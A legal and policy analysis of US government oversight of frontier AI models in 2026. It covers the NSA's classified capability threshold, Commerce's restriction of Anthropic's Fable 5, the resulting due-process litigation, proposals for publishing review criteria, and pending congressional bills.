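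Anthropic could have made a similar argument in June. It already had paying customers for Fable 5, much as Ralls already owned the wind farm projects, and the main evidence was a report by Amazon, a private company. A developer has a weaker claim if officials delay its model before launch, because it loses less that a court would recognize as property. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers the due process risks of a government approval system negligible, but advises regulators to define what a laboratory is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

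*Ralls* would help a company less if officials relied on a classified test score. They might have to confirm that they had relied on NSA's assessment and release any unclassified parts of it. A judge could read the rest in private, but the company's engineers could not point out mistakes in it.

### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Department of War

Two courts reached opposite conclusions about due process in 2026, in cases that arose from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred its own contractors from using Claude in work for the department.

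In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Her *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) found that the government had violated the First Amendment and due process. The government had publicly barred the company without first giving it notice or a chance to respond. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), Lin also found that the department had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding. This is a practical reason to hear from a developer before restricting its model, since the developer may catch a mistake that officials missed.

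A month later, the department won the case about the other law, which covers federal purchases of information technology. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held that the department satisfied due process by promptly giving Anthropic its reasons and then a fair chance to contest them. A hearing after the decision was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk" in the statute. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and the challenge was still pending in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

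Neither case involved a secret technical standard. The appeals court's decision matters more for AI developers because many lawsuits against federal agencies go through the courts in Washington. It suggests that officials who claim an emergency can restrict a model first and explain why soon afterward. The purchasing law also required the department to give notice and hear a response, but Commerce had no comparable duty when it sent its letter to Anthropic. A developer in that position would have to rely on the Constitution alone.

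Judges may also hesitate to interfere while a case is under way. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

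Even a quick court victory may come too late. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, 27 days after the government announced its action against Anthropic. That is fast for a federal court, but the company got Fable 5 back through negotiation in 19 days.

### Rules the government has not published

The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish certain rules and policies in the Federal Register without being asked. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), these include substantive rules and statements of general policy that apply to the public at large. If an agency doesn't publish one, it may not use it against a person who had no "actual and timely notice" of its terms.

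The Bureau of Indian Affairs denied welfare benefits to Ramon Ruiz because he lived near his reservation rather than on it, a restriction that appeared only in an internal manual. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that the bureau could not use the restriction against him, partly because the bureau had never published it.

This rule would probably not apply to the classified threshold, because the act exempts properly classified information from the duty to publish as well as from requests for documents. A developer would have to show that the threshold did not qualify for classification, which is hard to do without seeing it.

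The review framework is easier to challenge, at least for any parts that are unclassified. If Commerce restricted a startup's model for skipping a step in the framework, and the startup had never been shown the text, it could argue that officials were using an unpublished policy against it. OpenAI or Microsoft could not easily argue this, because officials briefed them in August and they had actual notice. The argument would therefore most help the small developers that the White House left out. The government would probably reply that a voluntary arrangement imposes no obligations, and that Commerce had acted under a different law.

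The same statute governs Protect Democracy's lawsuit for the framework's text. One of the exemptions the government cites, Exemption 5, protects communications within and between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers an agency exchanged with Indian tribes seeking a benefit for themselves. AI companies commented on a draft of the framework and have interests of their own, so their exchanges with officials look similar. Courts also generally do not let agencies use this exemption to withhold final policies that are already in effect. These are good arguments for releasing the final text, but they do not apply to the government's separate claim that some of the material is classified.

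A developer would have less success arguing that NSA should have asked for public comments. Agencies must normally do so before they issue binding rules, but 5 U.S.C. 553 exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function". NSA is part of the Department of War, and the threshold is meant to identify dangerous hacking abilities. The developer could reply that selling commercial software is not a military function, but nonbinding policy statements are exempt anyway.

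### Classification that restrains competition

Executive Order 13526 prohibits officials from classifying information in order to restrain competition. The ban concerns their motive, so a startup challenging the secret threshold would need strong evidence of why officials classified it, such as an email in which an official proposed secrecy to protect a favored company. The startup could point out that large companies have employees with security clearances who can learn the threshold, but such harm to competitors is only weak evidence of motive.

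No company has defeated a classification decision on this ground in a leading case. The executive order creates no right to sue, and courts usually defer to officials who can describe a plausible harm from disclosure. A developer could instead complain to the Information Security Oversight Office, which accepts complaints from outside the government. Its director can require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the order, although the agency may appeal to the President. A complaint costs much less than a lawsuit, but the director reports to the same administration that set the threshold.

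### Export controls and voluntary programs

Congress has made export control decisions unusually hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual rules on public comment and from ordinary court review of whether an agency acted reasonably, but not from the duty to publish rules under 5 U.S.C. 552. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers. The second argument rarely works, and the Supreme Court compared it to "a Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company because the company had not shown that Commerce had violated a clear legal command.

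This seriously weakens what might otherwise be the best argument against the order on Fable 5. Commerce treated letting foreigners in the United States use the models as a "release" of technology to them. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and that those rules do not count sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. A Fable user sees even less, only the model's answers. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on those answers. The essay's arguments might well persuade a judge who was free to choose the better interpretation, but a judge looking only for a clear violation could side with Commerce because the question is new.

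No court has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the 2018 law and a separate law on economic emergencies (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). It dropped the case after Commerce lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). Legion might have been able to continue, since Commerce said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but few small companies would pay for a lawsuit over a product they had already got back.

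Suing over the voluntary review would be harder still. Courts normally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, a test from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). NSA's decision that a model is "covered" does not by itself require the developer to do anything. Executive Order 14409 also has a clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue simply because a review took 45 days instead of the 30 mentioned in the order. Most executive orders include this clause, and it does not cancel rights under the Constitution or a statute.

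A company could try to prove that a "voluntary" request was really a threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official who had allegedly pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. But that case depended on freedom of speech, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of an AI model. Mark and Scher think it probably protects algorithms but not model weights. They also expect courts to allow a well-designed approval system even if it restricts some speech. That prediction might not apply to the current arrangement, which has no published procedures.

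A developer would therefore have the strongest case if its model were already on sale and officials issued a formal order against it but refused to explain the order. The developer could ask for the unclassified evidence under *Ralls*, and add a fair-notice defense if officials tried to punish earlier conduct. The argument about unpublished policies is a reasonable second choice for a company that has never seen the framework. OpenAI's position in June was much weaker because it had agreed to an informal request and had no order to challenge.

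### NSA as standard-setter and judge

The NSA helps set the threshold for covered models, and its director also decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this makes the process less credible, because nobody outside it has the access and expertise to catch errors. Tech Policy Press made a related criticism in June. Drug approvals, vehicle safety reviews and environmental permitting use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually examine, whereas the order leaves the main decisions to an intelligence agency.

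One agency can legally have both roles, and the arrangement is not unusual. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for medicines and then applies them. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate a doctor and then judge the same case. The critics' stronger objection is that nobody independent checks NSA's work. A drug company can read the reasons for a rejection and challenge them in court. NSA's director must consult officials such as the National Cyber Director, but the order does not let them overrule NSA, and they all serve the same President.

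NSA also employs expert hackers and can protect the test material, advantages that a replacement would lack. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said that outside testers have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is a fair objection to relying on private auditors, but some research organizations already do classified work for the government.

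### Three proposals for publishing more

Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August for an unclassified explanation of its policy, with a classified annex if necessary. They warned that customers could turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process might cut off American ones at any time, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The three proposals below are more detailed, and all would keep some technical material secret.

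| Proposal | What officials would publish | Who would decide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Mooy | The types of capability that make a model covered, how NSA decides, and yearly statistics | NSA's director, with an appeal to another authority | Officials need to write reasons and finish on time |
| Federation of American Scientists | Criteria for trusted partners | Federal agencies, after an outside research center has assessed the model | Extra time and money for the assessment |
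| Atlantic Council | Criteria for restricting a model, including notice periods and appeals | NIST's testing center would make findings, and Commerce would enforce them | A larger testing center, and perhaps less openness from companies |

De Mooy takes export controls as the model. For decades the government has published limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a computer, so that companies could tell whether they needed a license, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. An AI version could list the hacking abilities that lead to a review and keep the test questions secret. De Mooy suggests adding a public screening measure, such as the amount of computing power used in training, so developers know early that they may face a review.

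The comparison with encryption is imperfect because an engineer can read a key's length from a product's design, whereas a model's hacking score depends on the tools, time and instructions that testers give it. People could still dispute whether a model fits a published category such as "can take over a well-defended company network without human help", but the category would give developers far more information than they have now.

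The main security objection to publishing criteria is that companies design products to stay just below a published limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers chips modified to fall below one of the limits, and Commerce had to rewrite the rule a year later. De Mooy accepts that developers could do the same with a limit on computing power and wants officials to be able to update the criteria. Broad categories of ability would be harder to evade than a single number, but developers would also find it harder to predict how officials would apply them.

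De Mooy would also let a developer release its model if the review period ran out. Officials who found a serious danger on the last day might then have too little time to act. They could still restrict the model under another law, but would have to name that law and give reasons. Publishing yearly statistics on reviews carries a smaller risk. With so few frontier developers, outsiders might guess which model an entry referred to, but a yearly total would reveal very little about how NSA tests models.

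The Federation would keep the threshold classified but have assessors outside NSA check the agency's work. The Department of War would appoint federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit organizations that work mainly for the government, as the assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and government contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

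These centers would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Institute for Defense Analyses center works for NSA, so it would be a poor check on NSA's decisions. Adding assessors would also give more people access to secret tests and unreleased models, and could take up much of a 30-day review. The Federation considers the cost manageable but doesn't estimate the delay. Even if the assessors caught every error, a developer would still not know the threshold.

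The Federation's other, simpler idea is for NIST to consult NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A hospital network or software company could then see whether it was eligible for early access, which it cannot do now. The security objection is that a foreign intelligence service could set up a front company to match the criteria. Officials could reduce this risk by continuing to vet each applicant and keeping the list of approved partners private.

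The Atlantic Council article responds most directly to the Fable 5 shutdown. It asks Commerce to publish the criteria for restricting a model that is already on the market, including how to tell a flaw the developer can fix from a national security emergency. NIST's testing center would lead the evaluations in place of the intelligence agencies, and Commerce could restrict a model only on the center's written finding. For emergency orders against a widely used product, the article proposes three safeguards:

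- Officials must find in writing that the model is causing broad, ongoing harm.
- They must send the finding to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours.
- The order expires after 30 days unless officials renew it with new evidence.

The expiry date would not have helped Anthropic, because Commerce lifted its order before then. The written finding might have made a large difference, since officials never publicly identified any harm that Fable 5 had caused. Requiring a finding of actual harm is also the proposal's weakest point for security, because officials who learn that a model could shut down hospitals should not have to wait until somebody uses it that way. Requiring them to show a serious and imminent risk instead would meet this objection and still force them to state their evidence.

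The testing center would also have to grow considerably, as the Atlantic Council article acknowledges. The article warns that companies may stop sharing information with the center if that information can lead to an order against them, so it advises against criteria that depend on what companies volunteer. That seems right, but the center learns a great deal from companies that voluntarily give it models with reduced safeguards, and it might lose some of that access if it became an enforcer.

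The administration could publish categories of ability and criteria for partners without new legislation or a new agency. These would be the easiest improvements, and they would reveal little that an adversary could use. Changing who judges the models is harder. A later administration could reverse any of these steps unless Congress wrote them into law.

### Bills pending in December 2026

Several bills would replace parts of the current arrangement. None had become law by early December.

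| Bill | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Requires safety disclosures, incident reports and independent audits, and creates an emergency power | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July; a sponsor is revising it |
| American AI Security Act | Makes NSA's review before release mandatory | Introduced November 10; referred to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
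| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and lets Commerce block a release | Discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Requires a license before a developer releases an advanced model | New in the Senate |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lets the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee since July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Has Commerce designate risky models, whose developers must report dangerous incidents | Introduced in the House |
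| Secure AI Development Act | Creates a framework for testing models before deployment | Introduced in the Senate on July 21 |

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR bills would all create a new regulator within the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. A Commerce regulator would address the complaint that an intelligence agency makes the main decisions. SAFE relies on government evaluators to do the testing, while the other two bills rely on independent organizations. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill but criticize its timetable, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. They think MONITOR's licensing system would formalize what the administration already does.

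The FRONTIER Act has the clearest public criteria. As introduced, it covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as "large" and takes on further duties if it has $50 million in revenue and spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A company could check these figures in its own records. Representative Lori Trahan outlined her revised version on November 19 but had not released its text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revision.

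A company can also check whether the Kill Switch Act covers it. The Act applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. But the company would also need to know how serious an incident has to be before officials can order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would base its criteria on what models can do. Commerce would set the thresholds after consulting developers, academic researchers and security officials, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. This would give more people a say than the June order does, but consultation would not by itself make the thresholds public.

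The American AI Security Act would do the least to reduce NSA's role. The bill, from Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require developers to give NSA their models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The reviews would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the current benchmark does not measure.

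Commerce would define the covered models in regulations, which agencies normally publish. NSA could still base its recommendations on secret tests. A developer would have a much better legal case than it has now, because it could no longer opt out of the review and NSA's recommendations would have direct legal consequences. Making the review mandatory without publishing more about it would probably lead to the lawsuits that the voluntary arrangement has so far avoided.

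These bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. The others will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass a bill in the House on their own, but would usually need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

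Bloomberg reported in July that the administration might create an independent AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Brokers can read that body's rules and appeal its disciplinary decisions to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI regulator built the same way would give developers both rights unless its founders exempted the classified benchmark.
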